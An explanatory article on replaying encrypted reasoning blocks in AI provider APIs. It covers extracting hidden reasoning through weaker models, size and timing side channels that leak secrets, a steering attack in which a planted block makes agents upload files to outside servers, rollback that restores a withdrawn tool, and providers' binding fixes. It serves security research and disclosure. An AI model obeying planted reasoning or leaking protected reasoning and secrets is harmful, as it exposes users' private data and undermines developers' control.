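Altered blocks always caused an error, so Green replayed intact blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic where they did not belong. Both companies' APIs accepted old blocks later in the same session, in other sessions, and in sessions under a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from a different model, while the Claude models "got fussy about this".

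An accepted block does not necessarily affect the answer. The server may decrypt a block but discard the reasoning before the model reads it, as OpenAI did with reasoning from earlier turns on o3 and o4-mini. Green therefore looked for signs in the output that the model had read the replayed block, and usually found none. But in one test, he took a block in which GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it in a new session on another account. The model gave the same number without any prompting. A correct guess is unlikely, so the contents of the block must have reached the model.

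Green could not turn this into a reliable way to read hidden reasoning. When he told the model in the first session to withhold data from the user, the model in the second session mostly withheld it too. He suspected that someone else could make the method reliable, and gave this as one reason for publishing.

He also warned developers who build chat services on these APIs that users who can insert structured data into the conversation could add a reasoning block from somewhere else. The provider would accept the block as genuine, and the developer could not read it.

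### What size and timing reveal

Encryption hides the contents of a reasoning block but not its length. Green tested whether the length could reveal a secret. He put a secret byte in the developer's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then gave the model a task that needed much more reasoning if a particular bit of the secret was 1 than if it was 0, but had the same visible answer either way. He ran 80 trials, ten for each of the eight bits, and could tell the ones from the zeros by the size of the encrypted blocks.

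Response time gave a very similar signal, and a person using a chat window can time the answers without ever seeing the blocks. OpenAI's API also reports the number of reasoning tokens directly. Padding every block to the same size would therefore remove only one of three sources of the leak.

The method is slow. At ten trials per bit, a 1,000-character secret would take 80,000 requests. Green recovered secrets he had placed in an application's instructions, but when he looked for the providers' own system prompts, he got only plausible fabrications from the models. He concluded that GPT and Claude have no system prompt when a developer uses the API, and he did not try the ChatGPT or Claude websites. But Bolin describes a system message that OpenAI's server writes, so Green may have failed for another reason.

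This leak comes from the model doing a different amount of work for each value of the secret, so better cryptography would not fix it. Green's best suggestion was for a model to check whether it is allowed to reason about something before it starts, though he acknowledged that such a check often requires reasoning too.

Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programmes before he published. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays or the side channels, but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green thought this was mostly reasonable, but he still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers in general had seen no security implications,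 but in Green's account only Anthropic gave that answer.

### Replay across sessions, users and models

Panfilov and colleagues built on Green's work and found the method he had been looking for. They assumed an attacker with an ordinary API account and no access to the provider's servers. The attacker might replay blocks from their own requests to read the reasoning that the provider hides from customers, or replay blocks that somebody else has published.

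The researchers distinguish three kinds of replay. In the coding example, they would work as follows:

- **Across sessions.** The client takes the reasoning about test_auth.py and puts it in a conversation about something else. The researchers also include moving a block to a different position in its own conversation.
- **Across users.** Someone finds the block in a published log and sends it from their own account.
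- **Across models.** The client sends the block to a different model from the same provider.

A tag that covers only the reasoning will pass in all three cases, because the reasoning is unchanged. Replay across models also has a legitimate use, since a developer may want to switch to a cheaper model partway through a task and keep the earlier reasoning.

In July 2026, the researchers tested which models could use each other's reasoning blocks. They tried six models from each provider, or 36 combinations of source and recipient, and counted a combination as working only if the recipient responded to the replayed reasoning. This is a stricter test than checking that the API returned no error.

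| Provider | Models | Working combinations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 36 | Only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5; GPT-5-mini; o4-mini | 21 of 36 | The three older models could use only their own blocks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 of 36 | None among these six |

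The Claude results are more permissive than Green's from May. He may have used different models, or Anthropic may have changed its checks. Fable 5 shows that Anthropic could already keep one model's reasoning away from its other models. For OpenAI's older models, the cause could be a deliberate check or a newer block format that those models could not read.

### Recovering the hidden reasoning

Replay across models mattered most because models from the same provider differ in how well their reasoning is protected. The strongest models are trained not to reveal it, and the provider may also filter their output. Cheaper models often have weaker protection. Panfilov and colleagues sent blocks from strong models to weaker ones and got them to write out the reasoning in their visible answers. This did not require breaking the encryption, because the provider's server decrypted each block as usual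 and gave the text to a model that was more likely to reveal it.

Because the researchers had no access to the original reasoning, they used its length to check the copies. They gave each source model 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported. They then sent the recovered text back to the same model as ordinary input, so that the same tokenizer would count it. The comparison is a ratio:

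*r* = recovered tokens / reported reasoning tokens

A complete copy should have a ratio close to 1. In a shorter account of the work, Panfilov and colleagues report a median of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of copies within 5% of the original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries customers normally see.

This is good evidence that the weaker models were copying. Summaries would have been shorter, and the lengths of newly invented solutions would not have followed the originals so closely from one problem to the next.

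A matching length does not prove that every word is right. If a copy changed "the program passes the test" to "the program fails the test", its length could stay the same. A copy of an 8,000-token trace could also omit 400 tokens and still be within 5% of the original length. The comparison depends on the API's token counts being exact, which the researchers assumed because customers pay by the token. The longest traces cluster at a 12,000-token generation limit, so a match there may partly reflect the limit.

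Specific details are better evidence of what the reasoning contained. The researchers examined 75 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 runs of GPT-5.5 on ClawBench, a benchmark of everyday online tasks in which the agent receives the personal details of an invented person. The reasoning they recovered from both models included that person's name and street address. A weaker model making up the text would be very unlikely to produce the right address.

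The recovered text sometimes did not match the official summary. For one mathematics competition problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly calculation, but in the recovered text the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before calculating anything. The summaries also did not show that GPT models often reasoned in a compressed, repetitive style that was hard to follow. A developer who relied on the summaries could therefore misunderstand how a model had reached its answer.

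Recovered reasoning can also contain material that the model withheld from its answer. The researchers took a harmful request about car theft from a safety benchmark and reworded it. Opus 4.8 answered with harmless advice for car manufacturers, but its reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Although this was only one example, it shows why filtering visible answers may not be enough once someone can read the reasoning.

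Competitors could use the recovered reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 traces through Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720. If the blocks came from published logs, the attacker would not need to query the stronger model, so monitoring on that model would detect nothing unusual. Even approximate reasoning is useful for training. Panfilov and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which training on reconstructed reasoning raised a small model's score on a mathematics test to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone.

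The researchers also looked for signs that other companies had trained on Claude's reasoning. They gave Kimi-K3, an open model, the first 1% of Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 problems and let it write the rest. Its visible answers then shared more wording with Opus's answers on 29 of the 30 problems. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. Panfilov and colleagues call the result inconclusive because they tested few problems and had imperfect copies of the reasoning. Similar wording could also have causes other than distillation.

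### Private data in published logs

Developers often publish their agents' logs so that others can study or reproduce the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks. They describe the logs as coming from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but their appendix lists 237,209 blocks from GPT and 78,111 from Claude, leaving none from Gemini.

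A language model searched the recovered text for anything sensitive and flagged 27,165 blocks. Many of these contained only placeholders or the names of settings. A second pass checked 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found real private data in 1,028. These made up 0.3% of all blocks but came from 328 sessions, or 4.9% of all sessions. Since the second pass did not cover every flagged block, the true figures could be higher.

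The paper gives several totals for the number of distinct items. The detailed counts in its appendix show how they fit together:

| Type of item | All sessions | Without benchmark sessions | Found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

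The first three types total 912, as in the main text, and the "other" items bring the count to 941. The abstract's figures of 367 and 182 include benchmark sessions, where much of the personal information belongs to invented people. The 704 figure is more useful for judging the risk to real users. It includes 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 email addresses.

Of the 704 items, 279 are file and repository paths, most of which are probably much less sensitive than a password. The instructions for the second pass excluded file paths but also required keeping a whole group of values if any one of them was real, which may be why the paths were included. They also required counting a well-formed key even if the text described it as revoked, so the 62 API keys may not all work.

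Of the 704 items of private data, 64 (about 9%) were absent from the visible part of the log. Anyone could have read the other 640 in the published text. Panfilov and colleagues argue that the 9% figure understates the problem, because removing the visible copies would not have removed the copies in the reasoning. A user can delete an encrypted reasoning block but can't edit it.

Asking an agent to remove private data from a session can create a new copy of that data, because the model may list it in its reasoning while working out what to remove. For example, if a coding agent has found a password in test_auth.py and the user asks for a version of the conversation that is safe to publish, the visible text may omit the password while a new reasoning block contains it. The researchers suggest that other hidden items may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, but they could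 not tell which explanation applied in each case.

### How a genuine block can steer a model

Replay can also put unwanted reasoning into a conversation. The provider's tag prevents an attacker from writing a block by hand, but the attacker can ask the provider's model to think about an instruction. The provider then encrypts that reasoning and attaches a valid tag.

If the block later appears in someone else's conversation, the model receives the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning. A model can be trained to treat instructions on a web page with suspicion because they come from outside, but an instruction in a reasoning block looks like something the model has already considered and decided to do. The user and any software monitoring the conversation see only encrypted text.

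Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. They first took a reasoning block from o4-mini that contained an instruction to upload files and moved it into a conversation where the user wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to write a script to edit a presentation. The script made the edit and also sent the presentation to an outside server. They then put a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research task by Opus 4.7. When the task resumed, Opus uploaded its notes to an outside server after every change.

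The paper gives no success rates for these attacks, so it shows only that they can work. Most users would never put a stranger's blocks in their own conversations, but people who resume a published or shared session are at risk. Resuming one can be worthwhile when repeating a long task would be expensive.

### One key or many?

Green inferred from his replays that each provider was "probably" using a single global key for all its reasoning blocks, and Panfilov and colleagues drew the same conclusion. They observed that the APIs accepted blocks from other accounts. This establishes that no account check stopped those replays, but not how many keys each provider had.

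Suppose a provider gives every account its own key and writes the key's number in the header of each block. If the server looks up the key by that number but doesn't check that the key belongs to the account making the request, a block from account 17 will work in account 18. A provider with only one key can prevent this replay by binding each block to its account.

*Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), however, describes a February 2026 problem with LiteLLM, which spreads requests across several model deployments. Some customers were using it with API keys from different OpenAI organisations or different regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The first request in a conversation worked, but the next one failed if LiteLLM sent it to a deployment with a different key. If LiteLLM chose at random among *N* such deployments, this would happen with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. OpenAI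 returned the error that the encrypted content's "organization_id did not match the target organization."

Kankute and colleagues explain that each organisation has its own key, so the second deployment could not decrypt the block. This is also an inference, and it fits the wording of the error rather badly. A server with the wrong key could normally detect only that decryption had failed. This error reported that two organisations did not match, so the server probably had to read an identifier from the block.

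In *Codex App*, a user reports the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key. The encrypted content in the report begins with "gAAA", which is consistent with Fernet, the format that OpenAI's 2025 samples resembled. If OpenAI was using Fernet, the identifier was probably inside the encrypted message, so the server would have decrypted the message before finding the mismatch. The error would then be evidence that the server could decrypt other organisations' blocks, using either one shared key or many separate keys.

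OpenAI rejected a block from another organisation in February but accepted blocks from other accounts in May, and none of the reports establishes why. Green's two accounts could have belonged to the same organisation, but the published logs in the later study came from many different users. OpenAI may have checked the organisation only for some models or types of access, or it may have removed the check for a time.

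Reports from other users don't resolve it either. The error in *Unable to use apikey to resume a session that was chatgpt* was only that the server could not verify the content, with no mention of an organisation. According to *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem*, developers of a tool for pooling ChatGPT accounts noted on 9 July that encrypted reasoning would not work after a change of account. This report is second-hand, and access through ChatGPT accounts may have had its own check. The article also reports that OpenAI had started encrypting messages between agents in June, so some of the resellers' errors may have involved those messages instead of reasoning.

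The number of keys matters if one leaks. Green pointed out that, with a single key, the secrecy of every Zero Data Retention customer's reasoning would depend on that key. Bolin's remark that OpenAI keeps these customers' decryption keys could mean that each has a separate key, but it is too brief to confirm this.

### Disclosure and fixes

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026. Before publishing, they sent their methods and preliminary findings to the affected providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers then found that the same attacks no longer worked. Their paper states that its main extraction results could not be reproduced as of August. The researchers deleted the private data they had recovered after classifying and counting it.

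In their shorter account, Panfilov and colleagues say the providers had largely fixed the problem by tightening their checks on reasoning blocks, for example by tying each block to its conversation and model. The failure of the original attacks is good evidence that something changed, but it does not rule out every other kind of replay.

The fixes also came too late for any reasoning that someone had already recovered. Panfilov and colleagues advise people who shared logs containing reasoning blocks to treat any private data in the model's reasoning as exposed, even if they had removed it from the visible text. They recommend deleting the blocks from future logs before publication.

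## Reasoning blocks are tied to a conversation, model and account, August–December 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 with a check it calls preserved thinking. When a client sends back an old reasoning block, the API compares everything before the block with what was there when the model wrote it, and the block fails the check if anything has changed. Two other checks control which models can read a block and which accounts can use it. Together, the three checks cover the replays across sessions, models and users that Panfilov and colleagues carried out in July.

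Those attacks had already stopped working in August, before any model had the preserved thinking check, so Anthropic had presumably changed something else first.

Anthropic says it introduced the check to make distillation harder. A user could edit the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic says such edits are common in large distillation campaigns, which may use thousands of fake accounts.

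### What the prefix contains

Anthropic defines the prefix as the system prompt, the set of tools and every message before the block. The client has to send all of this back byte for byte. Developers can freely change other settings, such as the maximum length of the answer.

If a message refers to an image or document by its web address, the prefix contains the bytes that the server fetches, not the address. The link can therefore change every hour as long as it leads to the same file, but a fixed address for "the latest screenshot" causes a failure once the image changes.

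The prefix also excludes reasoning blocks. Each reasoning block records the one before it, even when that block belongs to an earlier turn. A client may therefore remove reasoning from the start of the history, but removing a block from the middle invalidates every later one.

The API checks the conversation as the client sent it, which can differ from what the model reads. For example, Anthropic's server can clear old tool results or replace older messages with a summary before it builds the prompt. Neither change causes a mismatch, but if the developer deletes the same tool results on their own computer, the later reasoning blocks fail the check.

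By default, the API rejects the whole request when it finds a mismatch, and the error identifies the first failing block. Developers can choose to have the API drop that block and all the reasoning after it instead. The request then succeeds, and the response lists what was dropped and why. Anthropic doesn't charge for dropped blocks. Dropping is the default in its batch service, where one bad request could spoil part of a large overnight job.

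### A possible construction

Anthropic's rules suggest how the check might work. The formula below is a reconstruction from the documented behaviour, not a published design. For the *i*th reasoning block in a conversation:

*a*ᵢ = (H(*S*), H(*T*), H(*M*ᵢ), H(*B*ᵢ₋₁), model, account)

(*c*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) = Encrypt(*k*, *n*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

*B*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

H is a hash function, *S* the system prompt, *T* the tools, and *M*ᵢ the messages before the block, without their reasoning. *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous reasoning block and *R*ᵢ the new reasoning. Encryption works as before, with key *k* and nonce *n*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ is the associated data. The account would be included only on models that have an account check.

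In the simplest version of this design, the server would recalculate *a*ᵢ from each request and use it to decrypt the block. Decryption would fail in the same way whether the prefix had changed or the block was damaged, so the server could not tell which had happened, or which part of the prefix had changed. But according to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, its API returns different errors for the two cases. The error for a changed prefix usually names the part that changed, such as the list of tools.

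Since 14 September, developers whose accounts do not have the prefix check enforced have been able to ask for a report of the blocks that would have failed it. Anthropic notes that these blocks still reach the model unchanged, which is further evidence that the server can decrypt a block even when the prefix is wrong.

The block therefore probably carries its own copy of *a*ᵢ, as in the last line of the formula. The server can first use this copy to verify the tag, which shows that nobody has altered the block or its record of the prefix. It can then recalculate the values from the request and compare them one by one. If they differ, the server can return an error, drop the block or let it through, depending on the account's settings. Anthropic could also do this by putting the values inside the encrypted message.

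Comparing the values after decryption would also suit the model and account checks. An exact match would be too strict, because some models can read other models' blocks and linked accounts can share blocks.

The formula is too simple in at least one respect. Anthropic's error can identify the first message that differs, but a single hash of all the messages can only reveal that something differs. The real blocks may contain a separate hash for each message, or the server may keep its own records.

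### Five edits to one conversation

Suppose a user works on test_auth.py with Claude Fable 5.2 over three turns. The user first describes the failing test, then sends a screenshot by giving its web address, and finally pastes in the code that the test covers. Claude reasons before each answer, so the history contains three reasoning blocks, each followed by a visible answer. The client now prepares a fourth request and makes one of these edits:

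| Edit | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a message | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Change the system prompt | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Remove block 1 | Removed | Valid | Valid |
| Remove block 2 | Valid | Removed | Invalid |
| Change the image behind the address | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

An appended message comes after all three blocks, so it doesn't change their prefixes. Changing the system prompt invalidates all three blocks because it comes before them.

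If the client removes block 1, Anthropic still accepts the request, even though block 2 records block 1 as its predecessor. The server presumably checks a block's predecessor only when the request contains an earlier reasoning block. Block 3 remains valid because block 2 still comes directly before it. If the client removes block 2 instead, block 3 fails because it records block 2 as its predecessor but now follows block 1.

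In the last case, the address in the request is unchanged, but the server fetches a different screenshot from it. Block 1 still passes because it comes before the screenshot, but blocks 2 and 3 come after it and fail.

By default, the second, fourth and fifth edits would each make the request fail. If the developer has chosen to drop blocks instead, Claude would answer without any earlier reasoning after the second edit, and with only block 1 after the fourth or fifth.

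Letting clients remove the oldest reasoning frees up space in the context window during long conversations. Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats reasoning in the middle differently. The restriction may be meant to stop a client from deleting a single thought, such as a decision to ignore a suspicious instruction, while keeping later reasoning that depended on it.

### A history without reasoning blocks

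A valid reasoning block is evidence that its prefix has not changed. A client that removes every reasoning block can rewrite the system prompt, the tools and all the messages without causing a mismatch. The visible answers stay in the history, but they are unsigned.

Preserved thinking stops a client from using real reasoning in an altered conversation, but the client can still alter the conversation. To prevent that, Anthropic would need something to verify in every turn. Some turns have no reasoning block, because Claude answers some requests without reasoning.

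Even when all the blocks are present, they don't cover the history after the last block. In the example, the prefix of block 3 ends just before that block, so it doesn't include the answer that followed. Suppose Claude answered that the bug was in the login code, and the client changes this to say that the test is wrong. All three blocks are still valid in the fourth request. If Claude then reasons again, the new block's prefix includes the altered answer, so restoring the original answer later would make the new block invalid.

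A client that invents a message and sends the same invention every time will never cause a mismatch.

The check also doesn't guarantee that the original instructions are still in force, because developers can append a system message mid-conversation that has the same authority as the system prompt. It only ensures that Claude still receives the original instructions along with the new ones.

### Which models can read a block

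The model check is separate from the prefix check and never causes an error. If the chosen model can't read a block, the API drops the block. This is a sensible default because developers have good reasons to change models, and some services switch models automatically when the first one refuses a request or is unavailable.

Anthropic lists which recent models can read each other's reasoning. On its own API, the rules for the models with preserved thinking are:

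| Model that produced the block | Models in this group that can read it |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers, follow the same rules as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 respectively. Fewer combinations work on some other platforms.

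A stronger model can generally read reasoning blocks from a cheaper one, but not the reverse. This blocks the main method Panfilov and colleagues used to recover hidden reasoning. Release dates also matter, so Fable 5.1 can't read blocks from Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which both came out after it.

Older reasoning has less protection. Haiku 5.5 can read blocks from Opus 4.8, one of the strong models in the July experiments. Whether anyone could now extract that reasoning depends on how well Haiku 5.5 resists requests to reveal it.

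Anthropic advises developers to keep sending reasoning blocks that the current model can't read. That way, if a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 and back, Fable can use its old reasoning again. If the client removed Fable's blocks while Opus was in use, the history might be missing reasoning from the middle, and later blocks could fail the prefix check.

### Which accounts can use a block

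The account check arrived with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. A reasoning block from that model works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. Accounts under the same parent organisation are linked automatically. If an unlinked account sends the block, the API drops it before it reaches the model, and the request continues.

Anthropic says this check is meant to keep shared or leaked transcripts from exposing private information in the reasoning, and to make it harder for distillers to collect transcripts with one account and continue with another after Anthropic bans the first.

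It should also prevent the steering attack, in which a stranger's reasoning block plants an instruction in somebody else's conversation. But it inconveniences people who share sessions for good reasons. A colleague in another organisation can still resume a published session, but Claude will have only the visible messages and may have to redo its earlier reasoning. The same happens when someone switches accounts during a Claude Code session.

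### Coverage in December 2026

Anthropic initially applied the prefix check only to new accounts on Fable 5.1. It said later models would enforce the check for all accounts, but the check again applied only to new accounts on the next three models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the first to enforce it for all accounts.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Prefix check enforced for | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
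| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | New accounts | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | New accounts | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | New accounts | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | New accounts | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All accounts | Yes |

New accounts are those created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic's guide to thinking also lists Mythos 5.1 among the models with preserved thinking, but the table on the help site does not.

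Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. This spared established customers but left a gap. Someone with an older account could copy an Opus 5.5 reasoning block from a stranger's published log and send it to Opus 5.5 in an unrelated conversation. Under the documented rules, the block would reach the model, because the model check allows this, Opus 5.5 has no account check, and the API doesn't enforce the prefix check for that account. Anthropic may have other safeguards that would catch the block.

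Developers with older accounts can have the API enforce the check for their own applications by specifying in each request what should happen after a mismatch.

### What developers have to change

Preserved thinking requires client software to treat the conversation as append-only, adding to the end without changing anything earlier. Many agents did not work this way. Some rebuilt the system prompt for every request to include the current time or remaining token budget. Others changed the list of tools as the task progressed, or cut old messages to save space.

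Anthropic describes temporary reminders as the most common edit. In the coding example, the developer might add a line after each set of tool results telling Claude to request several files at once. To stop these reminders from piling up, the software deletes the old one before adding the next. But Claude has already produced reasoning with the old line in its prefix, so deleting the line invalidates that reasoning.

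Anthropic's replacement is a system message that expires. The client marks the reminder to apply only until the next user message, and keeps it in the history permanently. After it expires, the server omits it from the prompt and doesn't charge for it. The prefix stays the same because the client still sends the message.

The other replacements also leave the earlier text unchanged:

| Old practice | Replacement |
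|---|---|
| Rebuild the system prompt | Keep the original and append a system message with the change |
| Add or remove tools in the tool list | Append a message that makes a tool available or withdraws it |
| Link to a file that may change | Upload the file once, or include its contents in the request |
| Delete old tool results | Have the server clear them from the prompt |
| Summarise old messages on the client | Use Anthropic's compaction |

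At first, developers could make a tool available this way only if its definition was already in the tool list. They could add a new definition during the conversation by marking it as deferred, because a deferred tool stays outside the prefix until something refers to it. From 22 September, a beta feature let developers put the definition in the appended message. This also lets them change how an existing tool works without editing the original list.

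### Compaction

Developers can still write their own summaries. The simplest method is to replace the whole conversation with a summary and continue from there. This leaves no old reasoning blocks that could fail the check. Anthropic says it trains Claude on long tasks with this method, and that the method performs about as well as more elaborate ones for most work.

When the software summarises the older messages and keeps the recent ones word for word, the recent reasoning blocks no longer match the conversation, because Claude produced them when the older messages were still in place. The developer can keep the recent messages and tool calls but has to drop the reasoning that went with them.

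Some agents write the summary in the background and swap it in when it is ready. Any reasoning blocks Claude produces in the meantime have the old messages in their prefix, so the software must then either remove them or keep asking the API to drop them for as long as they remain in the history. Anthropic also warns against compacting while a tool call is waiting for its result, because Claude needs its reasoning to finish that step.

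The signed summaries that Anthropic introduced on 14 September address both cases. The client replaces the older messages with the signed summary, and the reasoning in the recent messages can stay valid under conditions that Anthropic describes in a separate guide.

A signed summary could do this by storing a running hash. Let *m*ⱼ be the *j*th message in the conversation, and calculate

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *m*ⱼ)

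for each message in turn. If the summary replaces the first 40 messages, its signed block can contain *h*₄₀. The server can then continue from message 41 and reach the same values as before, even though the client no longer sends the first 40 messages. This too is a reconstruction. It would explain why a developer's own summary can't replace the prefix in the same way, since the developer could attach *h*₄₀ to any text they liked.

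### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Honest developers could complain that they have to rewrite working software because of what distillers do. Anthropic accepts that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and says the replacements support them. It also let most existing customers continue as before until they moved to Fable 5.2.

Developers who can't change their software immediately can set the API to drop the mismatched blocks. Claude may then have to repeat the lost reasoning, and Anthropic warns that output can increase significantly. Anthropic recommends the setting only as a stopgap. It isn't available on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 when the developer has turned off the reasoning Claude does before answering.

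Anthropic argues that append-only histories also save money, because the server can reuse its earlier work on an unchanged prefix. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens on Fable 5.1, but $0.25 per million for tokens it reads from its cache. A history of 200,000 tokens costs $2.00 to process afresh and $0.05 to read from the cache. A developer who rebuilt the system prompt for every request was already giving up most of that saving.

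OpenRouter, which routes requests between providers and gives developers access to many models through one API, says enforcement depends on which provider serves the request. An edited history may therefore work one time and fail another. OpenRouter passes the error on and does not drop the blocks itself, so developers who want them dropped have to choose that setting.

Some edits still have no good replacement. For example, a developer may want to delete a password that a user pasted into the second message, but doing so invalidates all the reasoning that followed. Having the server hide the password doesn't help, because the client still has to store and send it. Losing the reasoning may be for the best here, though, because Claude could have repeated the password in it.

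The restrictions also reduce openness, because independent researchers, as well as competitors, lose the methods for recovering hidden reasoning. Willison, who described these methods, wrote, "Sadly it looks like this has now been fixed".

### Effect on distillation

On 12 October, Anthropic said that the amount of reasoning distillers extracted from Claude had fallen by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

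These figures don't show how much preserved thinking contributed. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic had combined restrictions on moving reasoning blocks with two classifiers that look for extraction attempts and faster action against networks of fake accounts. Anthropic made the measurements itself, nobody had audited them independently, and it can count only the extraction it detects. At the time, the prefix check covered only new accounts, so the figures don't include any later effect of extending it to everyone on Fable 5.2.

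The classifiers matter because an attacker doesn't always need to alter the prefix. The attacker can append a message, which leaves every block valid, and use it to ask Claude about reasoning that Claude is entitled to read. Binding cannot stop a model from disclosing such reasoning. EchoCoT, a study of hidden reasoning, illustrated this in August 2026.

Anthropic says that its classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of requests. Since 24 September, it has charged for requests it refuses on these grounds, even if Claude has not yet written anything. Anthropic justifies this by saying that false alarms are rare in this category. KultureGeek notes that the charge makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but that customers who made innocent requests may find it hard to accept.

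### OpenAI and Google

The July attacks also stopped working on OpenAI's and Google's models after the researchers reported them, but it is less clear what those two companies changed.

OpenAI checks the model and the organisation, and it also gives advice about the prefix. By November 2026, its compaction guide referred developers to a section called "Keep the prefix unchanged" if they wanted to preserve reasoning while changing the history. The title suggests that editing the prefix can cause some reasoning to be lost, as it does with Claude, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI verifies the prefix cryptographically or discards the reasoning for some other reason.

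OpenAI has also added ways to change a conversation without editing its earlier parts. Developers can append an item that adds tools, or one that changes the amount of reasoning or the answer's format. These items closely resemble Anthropic's replacements and would be useful even without a prefix check, because OpenAI's server also reuses its work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

The evidence about Google comes from the experiments. Any of three changes could have stopped the extraction attacks: restricting which models read each block, tying blocks to their conversations, or training the weaker models to refuse.

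## Which replays require the server to keep state

Anthropic's prefix check compares a reasoning block with the messages before it, but it does not show whether those messages are the latest version of the conversation. A client can send the same request twice, or go back to an earlier version, and every block will still pass. Stronger encryption would not change this, because the server can only recognise old material if it keeps some state between requests.

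### Why a stateless check accepts the second copy

Let *k* be the server's secret key and *r* a request. A check that uses nothing else calculates

*V*(*k*, *r*) = accept or reject

If the client sends *r* twice, a stateless check gets identical inputs both times, so if it accepts the first copy it must also accept the second.

Making the check random doesn't help. If it accepts *r* with probability *p*, the chance that it accepts the first copy and rejects the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4.

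A clock adds a third input, which lets the server reject a copy that arrives after the permitted period. But two copies that arrive within that period still get the same result.

The server could also send the client a new random number and require it in the request. Ordinary TLS connections, which protect web traffic, do something similar. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* explains that the opening messages from both sides together determine the connection's keys. If an eavesdropper resends recorded client messages, the server replies with a new opening message, which produces different keys. But the server has to keep its contribution as state until the client answers, even if only for a fraction of a second.

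TLS doesn't prevent the replays at issue here, because the client opens a new, properly protected connection and sends old content through it.

### Four kinds of replay

| Replay | What the client sends | Does the prefix check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The same request again | No |
| Return to an earlier point (rollback) | An older version of the history, usually with a new message | No |
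| Two branches | Two requests that share a history and then differ | No |
| Move to another conversation | A block behind a different prefix | Yes |

In the first three cases, every block still has its original prefix. Two branches can each be valid, and the server can detect the split only if it has a record of one branch when it checks the other.

The last row has an exception when two conversations begin with the same system prompt, tools and user message, as often happens when a developer runs one test many times. A block from the first answer in one conversation then has the right prefix in the other, so a check on the prefix alone can't detect that the block was moved. The server could put a random conversation identifier in each block, but a client could copy the identifier along with the blocks.

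### A withdrawn tool comes back

The following conversation uses delete_branch, a tool that removes a line of work from a code repository. Anthropic uses it to show how a developer can withdraw a tool partway through a conversation.

1. The user asks the coding agent to fix test_auth.py. Claude produces reasoning block 1 and reads the file.
2. Claude produces block 2 and reports the fix.
3. The developer appends a system message that withdraws delete_branch for the rest of the session.
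4. The user asks for old branches to be deleted. Claude produces block 3 and explains that it no longer has the tool.

The client now resends steps 1 and 2, followed directly by the request to delete old branches. The tool list still includes delete_branch, because the developer withdrew that tool with a message and left the list unchanged.

Anthropic's list of valid and invalid changes does not cover cutting off the end of a conversation. Deleting a message invalidates the reasoning blocks after it, but this request has none after the cut. Blocks 1 and 2 still follow exactly the same content as before, and appending a new message is always allowed. These rules imply that both blocks should pass the integrity check and that Claude should have the tool again.

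In any conversation, each block's prefix lies entirely before the block, so cutting off the end can't change the prefixes of the blocks that remain. A client that has saved one valid conversation therefore has a valid copy of every earlier version of it.

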